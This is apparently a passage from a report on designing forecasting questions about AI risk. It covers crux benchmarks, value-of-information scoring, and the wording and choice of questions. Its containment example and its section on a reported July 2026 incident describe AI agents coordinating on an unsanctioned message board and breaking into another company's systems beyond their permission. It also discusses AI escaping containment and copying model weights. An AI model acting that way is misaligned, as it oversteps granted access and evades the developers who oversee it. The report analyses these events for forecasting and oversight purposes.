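| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.014 | 2.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.013 | 2.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.012 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.012 | 2.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.010 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.010 | 1.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.009 | 1.9 |
| Random timing | 0.007 | 1.9 |

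Only the top three models did significantly better than random timing. Even the best earned only about an eighth of the hindsight score, which nobody could reach in practice because many of the largest price changes come from events that no one foresaw.

The scores had a correlation of 0.90 with an index of general capability that combines more than 50 benchmarks. More capable models plausibly propose better questions, but the exact figure deserves little weight because there were only eight models and their scores were close together. When Dai and colleagues used the drop in entropy instead, which should give the same average in a large enough sample, GPT-3.5 Turbo rose to fourth place and GPT-5.4 fell to sixth.

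A separate test supports the main result. Dai and colleagues had three other models forecast the ultimate questions with and without the answer to a crux. The answers to Claude Opus 4.6's cruxes improved the average Brier score from 0.198 to 0.176, and the answers to GPT-5.4's helped much less. Many of GPT-5.4's high-scoring cruxes were about announcements and statements of intent, which can move a price without being much evidence of what will eventually happen.

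### The Louvre jewels

One of the 293 questions was whether any of the jewels stolen from the Louvre in October 2025 would be returned by the end of the year. The eight models' cruxes fall into three groups:

| What would produce a "yes" | Proposed by | Score (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| The arrest of a suspect, alone or as one of several possibilities | Five models, including the top three | 0.135 |
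| The arrest and charging of a suspect | DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.002 |
| The recovery of a jewel, or its appearance on the market | Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.0002 |

On October 25, French authorities announced two arrests, and the price rose from about 24% to 43%. Formal charges followed four days later, but the price hardly changed because traders had already taken the arrests into account. Requiring a charge as well as an arrest cut the score by a factor of about 60.

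This doesn't mean the answer to the stricter question was 60 times less informative. Someone who learned on October 21 that a suspect would be charged by mid-November would also have known that there would be an arrest, so they would have learned at least as much as from a "yes" on the arrest question. CruxBench measures how much is still news when a crux resolves, whereas the VOI calculations that McCaslin and colleagues used start from what people believe when they choose the question.

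The difference is still useful to anyone who wants early warning. In the audit example, the containment crux could resolve when the outside tester tells the government that it got past a developer's containment, or when the tester publishes a final report. The report might come six months later and contain nothing new to the government.

The eight models tended to propose similar cruxes for the same ultimate question, so asking several models may produce many versions of one idea and few new ideas. Among very similar pairs in which both cruxes had a numerical threshold, 84% used different numbers, and 24% of those pairs got different answers.

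### What the price changes can't show

A price can move for reasons unrelated to the crux's answer. Another of the 293 questions was whether NewJeans, a pop group in a contract dispute with its label, would perform again in 2025. Llama 3.3 70B proposed asking whether the group or its members would make a public statement about their plans. They announced their return, the price jumped, and the crux scored 0.502 bits. People learned something from the content of the statement but almost nothing from the "yes" itself, because an announcement that the group would never perform again would have produced the same answer.

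Dai and colleagues also checked how well the cruxes' answers matched the final outcomes. When the ultimate question resolved "yes", 32.4% of the cruxes had also resolved "yes", compared with 29.5% when it resolved "no". The difference could easily be due to chance. It was larger for each of the three best models, at 11 to 12 percentage points, but still not statistically significant. The comparison probably understates how informative the cruxes were, because a "yes" on some of them makes the ultimate outcome less likely, and these cruxes cancel out the others.

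Deadlines cause the opposite problem. About 64% of the cruxes resolved "no" because the event hadn't happened in time. Suppose traders think an arrest within 30 days is 40% likely. If no arrest comes, they will probably lower the price a little each day, and by the deadline there will be almost nothing left to learn. CruxBench would give the crux a score near zero, even though the month without an arrest was informative.

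The results are also out of date as a measure of what models can do. Dai and colleagues used past events, so they had to choose models that had not seen those events in training, and more capable models have come out since. The newer models should score higher if the link with general capability holds, but testing them fairly would require new questions whose answers nobody knows yet. The tested models also had only one attempt per question and no web search, and an organisation could easily change both.

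### Finding where a model's forecasts disagree

A model asked the same question repeatedly can give different answers. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) uses these differences to find out what the model's forecasts depend on. It defines a crux as a smaller question on which the forecasts disagree and whose answer might have changed the conclusion.

Their procedure has three steps:

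1. A model makes many separate forecasts of the same event.
2. A model compares every pair of forecasts and lists the factual questions on which the two differ. Nine forecasts make 36 pairs, and 30 make 435.
3. A smaller, cheaper model groups the questions that mean the same thing.

They tried this on 59 college basketball games with nine forecasts each and 15 Metaculus questions with 29 or 30 forecasts each. They also asked a model to name the cruxes in advance. For each event, they mixed 25 cruxes from each list, grouped the ones that matched, and counted how many groups contained cruxes from both lists.

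| | Groups with cruxes from both lists | Expected if the lists were shuffled together |
|---|---|---|
| Basketball games | 13.4% | 39.2% |
| Metaculus questions | 39.9% | 70.9% |

The overlap was below chance. The chance figure, in the right-hand column, is the share of groups that would contain items from both lists if all the items were grouped by meaning and their list labels were then reassigned at random. Two lists about completely unrelated subjects would have zero overlap, so the result means that the two lists clearly differed in content, not that the model was worse than useless at naming cruxes.

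For a question about whether Frontier Airlines would go bankrupt, the cruxes named in advance were about whether the company would have enough cash and whether demand for flights would weaken. The forecasts differed on more specific things, such as the restructuring of a rival airline, Spirit. On the Metaculus questions, the model that named the cruxes hadn't seen the web search results behind the forecasts, which may explain part of the difference. That can't explain the basketball result, because there the model had all the scouting reports used for the forecasts.

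Asking for more specific cruxes didn't increase the overlap on the basketball games. Extracting cruxes from a single finished forecast worked better than asking for them in advance. With this method, the overlap was 18.8% for basketball, fairly close to the 25.1% expected by chance, and no lower than chance on Metaculus. But one forecast still missed many of the cruxes that nine forecasts revealed.

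The full procedure is cheap. Comparing all 36 pairs for a basketball game cost an estimated six to eight cents, while asking for cruxes in advance cost about one cent. The comparisons cost about $4 per Metaculus question. These figures exclude the cost of making the forecasts. The small model used for grouping needed about 1/86 as much computing as the larger one that Reber and colleagues considered.

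### Two meanings of "crux"

A question can count as a crux for CruxBench but not for Reber and colleagues. Suppose a model forecasts the $10 billion outcome 30 times, and each time it estimates that the outside tester has a 20% chance of success and that a "yes" would triple the risk. The containment crux would be very informative, but comparing the forecasts would not reveal it, because these estimates are the same in all 30.

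A crux can also be a fact that is already settled. One of the basketball cruxes was whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in a game on March 7. That game was already over, so someone only had to look up the number. Forecasts can disagree about such facts because they drew on different sources or because one contains a mistake.

The procedure is therefore closer to Rosenberg and colleagues' search for disagreements between people, except that it compares forecasts from the same model. It produces a list of things to check as well as possible forecasting questions. Reber and colleagues counted every crux equally, so they don't know whether the ones a model failed to name in advance would have changed its forecasts much. Most of their experiments used small models, and they haven't tested whether the cruxes help people make better decisions.

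### When there is no market

A question about AI in 2035 usually has no active prediction market, and even if it had one, a month's events would rarely move the price much. An organisation can still use the generate-and-filter method and compare repeated forecasts, since neither needs a market, but it has to get its scores from conditional forecasts by people or models.

Models can supply the four probabilities in the VOI formula for hundreds of questions, but the numbers may not fit together. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measured this with events based on stock returns. A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss to anyone who accepts them all. For example, a model might give these probabilities:

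- The tester succeeds and the $10 billion of damage happens: 8%
- The tester fails and the damage happens: 8%
- The damage happens: 10%

The first two add up to 16%, so the third should be 16% as well. If the model bet at its own odds, someone could sell it a $1 ticket on each of the first two events for 16 cents in total and buy a $1 ticket on the third from it for 10 cents. The payouts would cancel out, so they would make six cents whatever happened.

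Andrews and Sarkar found substantial incoherence of this kind. It was worse when the events had more logical connections, as a crux and its ultimate question always do, and irrelevant details in the prompt could increase it about tenfold. Nobody has to wait until 2035 to run the check, because it doesn't depend on what happens. But passing it doesn't show that a forecast is good. A model that gave the damage a 10% chance whatever the tester found would pass, even if the tester's result should have changed the forecast.

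A partial solution is to test the question-writing system on shorter-range questions about AI that do have active markets, such as whether a certain bill will become law this year. If its cruxes do well there, that is weak evidence that the system can be trusted on longer-range questions. The evidence is weak because the events that matter over ten years may differ in kind from those that move prices over a few months.

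### Dividing the work between people and models

For now, it seems best to use models to generate many questions and check them, and people to decide which ones matter. The government's advisers in the audit example could proceed as follows.

The advisers would first decide on the ultimate question and collect about 100 texts on AI agents, including incident reports, interview notes, scenarios and unusual items from a horizon scan. Choosing these texts would be their main chance to introduce ideas that the models wouldn't propose themselves. At the rates that Bosse and colleagues report, 100 texts would yield about 560 candidate questions, of which about 60 would remain after filtering. The advisers should tell the models to look for the earliest observable event that would provide evidence on the ultimate question, and to write two or three versions of each promising question with different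 thresholds.

A model with web search could also forecast the ultimate question 30 times and list the points on which its forecasts differ. The advisers would look up any that already have an answer. For example, if half the forecasts assume that developers must report containment failures and half assume they don't have to, reading the law will settle it. The advisers could turn the remaining points into forecasting questions and add them to the other 60.

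Next, several models would estimate how informative each question is, in separate sessions and with as little irrelevant background as possible. The advisers could discard estimates that fail the coherence check and use the rest to cut the list to about 20. Advisers who disagree about the risk, such as Ana and Ben, would then rate those 20 themselves. At 20 minutes per question, this would take each of them just under seven hours.

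People should make the final choice because a model's view of the risk in 2035 is one more opinion without a track record, and the government has to answer for the decision. Models can also help resolve the questions. In the test by Bosse and colleagues, the agents gave the wrong result for about 4% of the questions a person checked, and a person took 13 minutes on average to resolve one. At that rate, the advisers could check all 20 answers in an afternoon.

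Nobody seems to have tested this whole arrangement on long-range questions about AI. The advisers could check part of it as they go by adding five questions chosen at random from those the models screened out, without telling the raters which ones they are. If Ana and Ben find these as informative as the rest, the models' screening isn't helping, and the advisers should spend more of their own time on the longer list.

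## Writing a question and checking it before release

The government's advisers now have about 20 promising questions, but most are only a sentence long. Somebody still has to write resolution criteria for each one, and if they do it carelessly, the answer can have little to do with the original concern.

### Drafting several versions

McCaslin and colleagues faced this task after their interviews. The experts had described worrying developments in a sentence or two, which the researchers called prompts. One writer took each prompt and used the interview notes to draft several different versions. The rest of the team commented, and the person who had conducted the interview had the final say. They compared the drafts on five points:

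- how much of the expert's concern the question captured, and how efficiently
- false positives, which are events that would produce a "yes" although they wouldn't have worried the expert
- false negatives, which are events that would have worried the expert but wouldn't produce a "yes"
- how easily someone could settle the answer
- how much effort forecasters would need to understand the question

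False positives and false negatives both lower a question's value of information, and the advisers can estimate by how much. The containment crux, to which they give a 20% chance of a "yes", scores 14% of the maximum with perfect wording. If loose wording also produced a "yes" in a quarter of the futures in which containment holds, the score would fall to 6.3%. A "yes" would then be 40% likely, but it would raise the probability they give to $10 billion in damage only from 10% to 17.5%. If strict wording instead missed half of the real failures, a "no" would be less reassuring, and the score would fall to 5.5%.

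The advisers might start with three drafts about containment:

| Draft | Possible false positive | Possible false negative | Settling the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will an AI agent escape from a large developer's computers by the end of September 2027? | An agent makes one brief, harmless slip | A developer keeps a serious escape secret | Hard, because it depends on what developers disclose |
| Will most of a panel of ten security experts call developers' containment inadequate? | The experts would call almost any security inadequate | The experts don't know about the worst holes | Easy, once someone has recruited the panel |
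| Will the outside tester get past the containment of at least three of the five largest developers? | A developer switches off a safeguard for the test | The tester has too little time or skill | Fairly easy, because the tester reports its results |

The version with the tester looks best, because the advisers can prevent its main false positive by setting rules for the test.

### What gets lost in the wording

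The highest-rated question for 2030 in the interview study shows how much can change between a prompt and the final text. The expert had imagined a "warning shot" in which AI locks many people out of "control of their own destiny" in some important administrative matter, for instance by putting them on a blacklist. The prompt also specified that this would cause significant harm and that the response would be insufficient. The finished question resolves "yes" if, by 2030, AI systems do any one of the following in a country:

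- keep at least 1% of the population from a substantial part of their money for a year, or freeze assets worth at least 0.5% of GDP for as long
- keep at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election, if the country is a liberal democracy
- restrict the movement of more than 3% of residents for three months
- restrict more than 10% of the population's access to the internet, or to parts of it, for three months
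- legally bar more than 5% of citizens from certain housing or jobs for a year

The writers added real figures for comparison. For example, about 2.5% of voting-age Americans can't vote because of a felony conviction, so the threshold for voting is twice that. These figures help forecasters and reduce the risk that something already common will count.

But the final text leaves out both the significant harm and the insufficient response, so a "yes" wouldn't show whether governments had acted on the warning.

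The list also allows false positives. Suppose a country makes social media companies keep out everyone under 16, and the companies use AI to estimate people's ages. If the excluded children make up more than 10% of the population, the question could resolve "yes", though this is hardly what the expert had in mind. But an AI system that wrongly and permanently cut 4% of citizens off from health care wouldn't count, because health care isn't on the list.

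The writers made some changes deliberately, because they wanted the questions to be informative as well as close to the prompts. They adjusted thresholds and dropped conditions that would have made the answer too predictable. One expert's prompt was that the heads of safety teams at leading AI organisations would put the chance of extinction from an AGI built with existing methods at 95%. The writers lowered this to a median above 50%. Another prompt was about AI systems buying more than $1 million of goods and services a year on their own. In the final version, the AI systems might instead have to handle at least 40% of purchasing at one large company. Both changes probably made the answers harder to guess, but a "yes" to either question no longer means what the expert meant.

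Joining conditions with "and" or "or" can also change a question a great deal. McCaslin and colleagues note that "and" can combine several weak signs into a stronger one, while "or" is useful when a single strong sign would miss too many of the relevant cases. Ten of their 25 questions about alignment combined different themes, eight of them with "and". Adding a condition with "and" makes a "yes" rarer, while adding one with "or" makes a "yes" harder to interpret, because forecasters have to average over several different events when they say how it would change their minds.

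Simple mistakes can remain after all this work. One question with a resolution year of 2037 depends on what a panel thinks of papers published between 2040 and 2050. Another, listed under 2027, has a deadline of 2030 in its text. Comparing the dates would have caught both mistakes. They didn't affect the main results because neither question was in the longer survey.

People should also rate the finished text, not a draft. When superforecasters first rated the question about extinction-level pathogens, its text left the virus's infectiousness and death rate blank. One of them gave answers worth 43% of maximum VOI. Two months later, with the complete text and more time, the same person's answers were worth 1.2%. McCaslin and colleagues think the new wording may explain the drop.

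### A list of desirable qualities

Bosse and colleagues list the qualities they wanted in the questions their system generated. They treated some as primary aims and others as secondary:

| | Primary | Secondary |
|---|---|---|
| A single question | Someone can settle it without ambiguity; better research and judgment consistently produce better forecasts; it resolves soon enough; the answer isn't nearly certain in advance | It is interesting; it is relevant to a decision |
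| A set of questions | It represents real forecasting tasks; it covers varied topics; it is neither too easy nor too hard; it is large enough to reveal differences between forecasters; the outcomes are largely independent | It has a planned spread of difficulty; it covers short and long horizons |

They also distinguish between two sources of difficulty, finding better information and making a better prediction from the same information.

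The list is for testing AI forecasters, so relevance to a decision is only secondary. The advisers should put relevance first. They can also relax the requirement that skill should improve the forecast. Bosse and colleagues would avoid asking whether a share price will pass a certain level, because nobody should expect to beat the market consistently. But the advisers would want to follow cyber insurers' share prices if those were a good early sign of damage from AI agents. Fidelity to a concern isn't on the list because the system started from news articles and company forecasts, not from somebody's worry.

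Resolution criteria can fail because the permitted sources don't publish the necessary data. This happened with two of the system's three questions that turned out to have no valid answer. A "no" can also be hard to establish. If the US attacked Greenland, it would be widely reported, so a lack of reports is good evidence that it hasn't happened. A lack of reports is much weaker evidence that a government hasn't published a tender for an extension to a data cable.

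Web pages change too. One question was whether a US government department would list certain grants on its website between mid-October and the end of December 2025. A model checked the page in January, saw that the last update fell within the period and settled the question on that basis. Another model, in at least one version of the test, looked up archived copies from the period, which is much safer.

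### One question written out in full

The advisers could write out the containment crux like this:

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Question | Between January 1 and September 30, 2027, will the tester get an AI agent past the containment of at least three of the five listed developers? |
| Purpose | To find out whether developers' containment holds against a determined attempt to break it. |
| Developers | The five companies that spent the most on computing for AI in 2026. The government names them when the question opens, and the list doesn't change afterwards. |
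| Success | An agent starts inside the developer's normal containment and uses a computer or account that the developer's rules forbid it to use. It does this in at least two separate attempts. Nobody gives it a password or switches off a safeguard. |
| Source | The tester notifies the government in writing of each success. The government publishes the developer's name and the date within a week. By October 15, the tester also publishes a list of the developers it tested and the results. |
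| Date | The successes must happen by the end of September 30, 2027, UTC. The question resolves "yes" as soon as the government announces a success against a third developer. |
| Edge cases | A decoy computer counts if the developer protects it like a real one. A success still counts if the developer later fixes the hole. An intrusion outside the tests doesn't count. If the tester has tested fewer than four developers and succeeded against fewer than three, the organisers cancel the question. |
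| Fallback judge | If the tester stops work, a named university laboratory replaces it. Three named security experts settle disputes by majority vote within 14 days. They may not work for a developer or forecast on the question. They follow the text where it is clear and the stated purpose where it isn't. |

Requiring two attempts keeps a single fluke from settling the question. The statement in October provides evidence for a "no", so nobody has to infer one from silence. Resolving the question at the government's announcement, instead of a later report, avoids the problem with the Louvre jewels, where traders learned almost nothing new from the formal charges.

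The cancellation rule covers developers that refuse to take part. Without it, three refusals would guarantee a "no", which forecasters might mistake for good news. Refusals could also be informative, so the advisers might ask separately how many developers will let the tester in.

Under this wording, a developer could still strengthen its containment for the months of the test and relax it afterwards. The advisers could let the tester choose the dates without warning the developer, though developers might not agree to that.

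### When people answer a different question

A question with a clear way to settle it can still mislead if people misunderstand what they are estimating, as a dispute over the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel shows. In November 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the panel, reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. In that scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer.

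The experts had not given that probability. Bouchard (2025) pointed out in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* that the institute had asked them what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best match for AI progress. Similarly, a forecast of a candidate's share of the vote is not the candidate's chance of winning.

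*Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts* (2025), an Effective Altruism Forum post by the pseudonymous writer titotal, took up the criticism and distinguished three questions. The main text of the institute's report described the answers as the probability of rapid progress. A footnote described them as the probability that the panel would choose "rapid". The survey itself asked what share of panelists would choose "rapid".

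Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress is 23% likely. The expert also thinks that the panel's most common choice will be "rapid" with 90% probability if progress really is rapid, and with 20% probability if it isn't. The chance that the panel chooses "rapid" is then:

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%

The extra 13 percentage points come from the panel's possible mistakes. Mistakes can raise the answer even if the panel doesn't lean toward "rapid". If the panel had a 10% chance of being wrong in either direction, the answer would still be 28%.

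For the share of panelists, titotal imagines a panel of 57 people. The expert expects 49 of them to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 13 if it isn't. No single number is right in both cases, so the best answer depends on how the organisers score it:

| Answer | Expected absolute error | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 13 panelists (23%) | 8.3 | 298 |
| 21 panelists (37%) | 12.6 | 230 |
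| 49 panelists (86%) | 27.7 | 998 |

If the institute scores by absolute error, the expert should give the median, which is 13 because that outcome has a 77% chance. (13 is also 23% of 57, but that is a coincidence.) If it scores by squared error, the expert should give the mean, which is 0.23 × 49 + 0.77 × 13 = 21. The post gives 11 and 20 instead, which would be right if the two possible votes were 11 and 51. According to titotal, the institute uses squared error, so an expert who believes the chance is 23% should answer 21 out of 57, or 37%.

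The calculation also works in reverse. Suppose experts expected 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if progress was rapid and 20% if it wasn't. If they followed the instructions exactly, an average answer of 23% would mean they thought rapid progress was only about 4% likely. If they all misread the item as asking for their own probability, it would mean they thought rapid progress was 23% likely. Nobody knows how many experts misread it, but at least one superforecaster who took part said he had. The item was three and a half pages long, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, with no reminder at the end of what to estimate.

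The institute defended the design, saying that people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true. An expert's own probability would then be impossible to score, but the panel's vote could still be counted. Ezra Karger, one of the researchers, added that it helps to separate an expert's views from the group's, since a stubborn person might call progress rapid whatever happens but still correctly predict what others will say. He also said that several other pieces of evidence supported each of the report's main findings.

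These reasons justify asking about the vote, but not presenting the answers as beliefs about AI. An answer of 50% could come from someone who thinks rapid progress is 50% likely and trusts the panel, or from someone who expects the panel to vote at random. As a solution, titotal proposes asking each person first for their own probability and then for a forecast of the panel's vote, which the organisers can score. This would add very little work for the experts, who have to read the scenarios anyway.

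By December 2, 2025, the institute had corrected the report. It now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose "rapid".

Bouchard originally objected to the "slow" scenario, the lowest of the three options. In that scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours by 2030, and household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. Bouchard thought this was far too much progress for the lowest option and might lead people to raise their estimates.

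One of the report's authors replied that the experts only had to choose the best match, so "slow" also covered anything slower. The author added that more scenarios would have made the survey longer and the answers less careful, and that some people had complained that the slow scenario had already happened. The author agreed that the report should have mentioned the "best match" wording.

The software part of the scenario no longer looks ambitious after METR's measurements in spring 2026, but the concern about wording doesn't depend on who was right about the pace of progress. Finding out whether the scenarios influenced the answers requires giving different versions to randomly chosen halves of the panel, and the institute says it is testing such effects. Another reader suggested defining "slow" as no significant improvement since 2025 and asking separately what AI can do today, which would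 keep disagreements about current AI out of the forecasts.

### Testing old questions on the events of 2026

Writers can look for faults in a question by applying it to a past event. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents coordinated on an unsanctioned message board and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Several older forecasting questions were about roughly this kind of event.

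One is the power-seeking question from the interviews. The incident meets the question's hacking condition. The $5 million minimum cost is very unlikely to be an obstacle, since its writers mention an estimate of $35 million for training a game-playing system in 2017.

The wording of the remaining requirement, an attempt to disable the system, has two problems. First, the expert's prompt was about conflicts that cause a developer to shut a system down, but the final text requires only that the shutdown come after the behaviour. If OpenAI retired the model behind these agents in 2028 to save money, the question could resolve "yes". Second, it is unclear what counts as the system. If OpenAI stopped the agents involved but kept using the same model, one judge might say that it had disabled an AI system and another that it hadn't.

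The other question, "By 2029, will an AI escape containment?", comes from the platform questions that McCaslin and colleagues collected. Its text requires an AI on one server to end up running on another as well, without anyone having intended this or deliberately copied it. Many people would say that an AI escaped in July 2026, but an agent can break into another company's computers by sending commands over the internet while its model stays on the original server.

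The agents would therefore have had to copy the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and run them elsewhere. Fourteen Metaculus forecasters gave a 7% chance that anyone would confirm before 2027 that the agents had taken any of OpenAI's weights. Even such confirmation wouldn't be enough without evidence that the copy ran. On present evidence, the incident doesn't count as an escape under this wording, which is a serious false negative.

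Other questions fit the incident better or worse because of small choices in their wording:

- The title of *Will an AI system be reported to have independently gained unauthorized access*, a question with a 2033 deadline, describes it almost exactly.
- *Will an AI system autonomously access restricted high-risk systems or data*, which runs until 2045, covers only AI that people use in the real world, "not just a lab demo". A judge would have to decide whether agents under test qualify, and whether misuse of the systems they entered could cause serious harm.
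- Manifold's *Will there be an AI loss of control incident* requires more than $100 million of damage in 2026 that someone can measure and attribute directly to the AI. A break-in that costs less, or whose cost nobody can establish, doesn't count.

The incident also shows why criteria about intention are hard to judge. People had given the agents their task. The AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn told Scientific American (2026) that the result was "clearly unintended" and that hacking another company was not an acceptable way to complete the task. A judge could say that the agents did what OpenAI wanted by forbidden means, or that they had stopped doing what it wanted. Whether an agent had permission to use a computer is usually easier to establish, so the advisers' question depends on permission. They should word the ultimate question about $10 billion of damage the same way, since "outside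 their developers' control" has the same ambiguity.

The writers could have found some of these faults without predicting the incident, by inventing test cases. The advisers could write ten short stories about agents, including one in which an agent breaks into another company's computers while its model stays on its developer's own. Three people who haven't seen the drafts would then decide how the question resolves in each story. If they disagree, the text is ambiguous, and if they agree on an answer that seems absurd, the text is clear but about the wrong thing.

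### A checklist before release

| Check | Sign of a fault |
|---|---|
| Show the final text to the person who raised the concern | A "yes" would change their forecast much less than the event they first described |
| Look for harmless events that would count | Someone thinks of one that is already common |
| Look for alarming events that wouldn't count | The title suggests "yes" and the text requires "no" |
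| Apply the text to past and invented events | Careful readers give different answers for the same event |
| Compare every date in the text | The evidence will appear only after the deadline, or two dates conflict |
| Look up the latest figure in the named source | Nobody can find it, or only the current version of the page exists |
| Decide what would prove a "no" | The only evidence would be an internet search that finds nothing |
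| Ask the judges and their replacements whether they will serve | One has a stake in the answer, or nobody has agreed to pay them |
| Ask a few forecasters to explain the question in their own words | Some describe a probability and others a share of people |

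## Choosing a set of questions

Forecasters have to return to a question whenever relevant news comes in, so the government's advisers can't follow all 20 of theirs. Suppose they have time for eight. The eight with the highest value of information (VOI) may not be the best set, because each score measures what one answer would add to present knowledge, not what it would add to the other seven answers.

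### Answers that overlap

Suppose a university laboratory plans its own version of the containment test. The advisers give each tester a 20% chance of getting past three developers, and a "yes" from either would raise their forecast of $10 billion in damage from 10% to 30%. Each question scores about 14% of maximum VOI, so both would be near the top of the list. But the two testers will probably get the same result:

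| | Laboratory succeeds | Laboratory fails |
|---|---|---|
| **First tester succeeds** | 18% chance, risk becomes 32% | 2% chance, risk becomes 12% |
| **First tester fails** | 2% chance, risk becomes 12% | 78% chance, risk becomes 4.8% |

One question alone scores 13.6%, and the two together score 14.4%. The second adds less than one percentage point.

The insurance question scored only 2.5%, far below the laboratory question. Suppose the insurers' decision is independent of the test, and the risk is 40% if the tester succeeds and insurers exclude damage by agents, 26% if only the tester succeeds, 10% if insurers exclude the damage but the tester fails, and 3% if neither happens. The containment and insurance questions together then score 16.7%. That is about three points more than the containment crux scores alone, and more than three times the gain from adding the laboratory question instead.

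### Answers that need each other

Two questions can also be worth much more together than apart. Suppose the advisers are considering these:

- Will a law that fines developers for hiding containment failures be in force by the end of January 2027?
- Will developers report at least twice as many failures in the first nine months of 2027 as in the same months of 2026?

| | Reports at least double | Reports don't double |
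|---|---|---|
| **Law in force** | 40% chance, risk becomes 4% | 10% chance, risk becomes 34% |
| **No law** | 10% chance, risk becomes 34% | 40% chance, risk becomes 4% |

If the law is in force, a jump in reports probably means that developers are obeying it, and no jump suggests that they are hiding failures. Without the law, a jump suggests that containment is getting worse. Knowing only one of the answers leaves the forecast at 10%, so each question scores zero on its own. Together they score 19%, more than the containment crux. Real forecasts would rarely cancel out exactly, but a ranked list could easily put both questions near the bottom.

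A common shortcut is to pick the best question first, then keep adding whichever one adds most to those already chosen. This would exclude the second tester, but it could miss the law and the reports, because neither adds anything without the other. Checking every set isn't practical, since there are 125,970 ways to choose eight questions from 20. The advisers could instead ask each rater to name any answer they couldn't interpret without knowing another.

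### Asking about combinations

McCaslin and colleagues asked seven superforecasters directly about combinations of answers to four of the highest-rated questions from the interviews. The questions were about people losing access to money or voting, extinction-level pathogens, a million deaths, and power-seeking AI. Four yes-or-no questions have 16 possible combinations of answers, and the superforecasters estimated how likely each combination was and how likely extinction would be if it occurred. The probabilities of the 16 combinations had to add up to 100%, and a spreadsheet showed the superforecasters the overall extinction risk that their answers implied.

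The group's estimate of extinction risk would be 10.7 times as high if all four answers were "yes", and 0.3 times as high if all four were "no". These combined effects can't be worked out from the earlier ratings of single questions, in which a "yes" multiplied the risk by 13.4, 1.9, 23.2 and 2.4 on average. Multiplying those together gives about 1,400, which would raise the group's starting estimate of 0.25% to far above 100%. Some of the difference comes from how the researchers averaged the answers, since a few extreme responses dominate the single-question figures. But the four events also overlap, so each one adds less risk once the others have happened.

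The group's starting estimate had also risen from 0.25% to 0.94%, because two of the seven had roughly quadrupled theirs. McCaslin and colleagues can't tell whether the increase came from events since the first survey or from thinking through the combinations.

The 16 pairs of answers are enough to calculate the VOI of any subset of the four questions. The method soon becomes impractical with more questions, because each one doubles the number of combinations, and eight questions would need 256. The advisers could use it for the three or four questions they most suspect of overlapping.

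### Joining two questions into one

Another option is to combine conditions in a single question with "and" or "or". McCaslin and colleagues argue that without knowing how two conditions are related, nobody can tell whether their values add up, reinforce each other or cancel out. An expert who joins two conditions identifies a relationship that matters. Joined questions also make up a large part of all possible questions, and forecasting platforms have few that combine different themes. McCaslin and colleagues suspect that most of the very best questions are joined questions, because adding independent information can usually make a good question at least slightly better.

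That is true of following two questions, but joining them discards information. The scores for the two pairs above are:

| | Containment and insurance | Law and reports |
|---|---|---|
| The better question alone | 13.6% | 0% |
| "Will both happen?" | 6.4% | 4.6% |
| "Will at least one happen?" | 11.7% | 4.6% |
| "Will exactly one happen?" | 3.4% | 19% |
| Both questions, asked separately | 16.7% | 19% |

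A joined question is never more useful than the two separate ones, because anyone who knows both answers can work out the joined answer. For containment and insurance, every way of joining the questions is worse than asking about containment alone. For the law and the reports, joining the questions with "exactly one" keeps all the information, but neither the experts nor the question-writers in the interview project used that form.

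There is a 6% chance that the tester succeeds and the insurers also exclude the damage. The more likely answer, "no", would lower the advisers' forecast only from 10% to 8.1%. A joined question saves forecasters from giving several probabilities, but they still have to read and research every condition. When McCaslin and colleagues made a "yes" more likely by removing conditions, the questions usually also became easier to read.

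### Answers that come too late

Learning whether developers fix the flaws found in the trial audits is worth $50 million to the audit decision. An answer that arrives in January 2028, after the government has decided, is worth nothing to that decision, though its VOI for the ultimate question hardly changes.

A late answer can still be valuable if the government can reverse its decision. Suppose the costs and benefits of audits are spread evenly over the eight years to 2035, and the answer arrives after one year. The government would start the audits anyway and stop them if the answer was no, losing about $12.5 million instead of $100 million. The one-year delay would reduce the answer's value only from $50 million to about $44 million. The delay would matter more if audits had large start-up costs.

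Choosing only questions that resolve in time has a drawback too, because near-term answers may reveal less about the long run, as the experts in the interview study expected. The advisers might give six of their eight places to questions that resolve by September 2027 and one to a question for 2030, when the government could review the rule.

### How quickly AI questions expire

A question with a distant deadline can become useless long before that deadline. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports on a survey of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel that closed on December 20, 2025. The median expert expected the best AI score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

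A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, which makes each one worth 6.7 percentage points. The best models at the time of the survey had solved one each, and GPT-5.2 solved five. With so few problems, luck could account for part of the jump, but AI had still reached the median forecast for 2030 about five years early.

The panel also expected slower progress in mathematics than occurred. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) asked experts whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems that each carry a $1 million prize. The median expert gave a 60% chance by 2040. A quarter of the experts said less than 30%, and another quarter said more than 81%.

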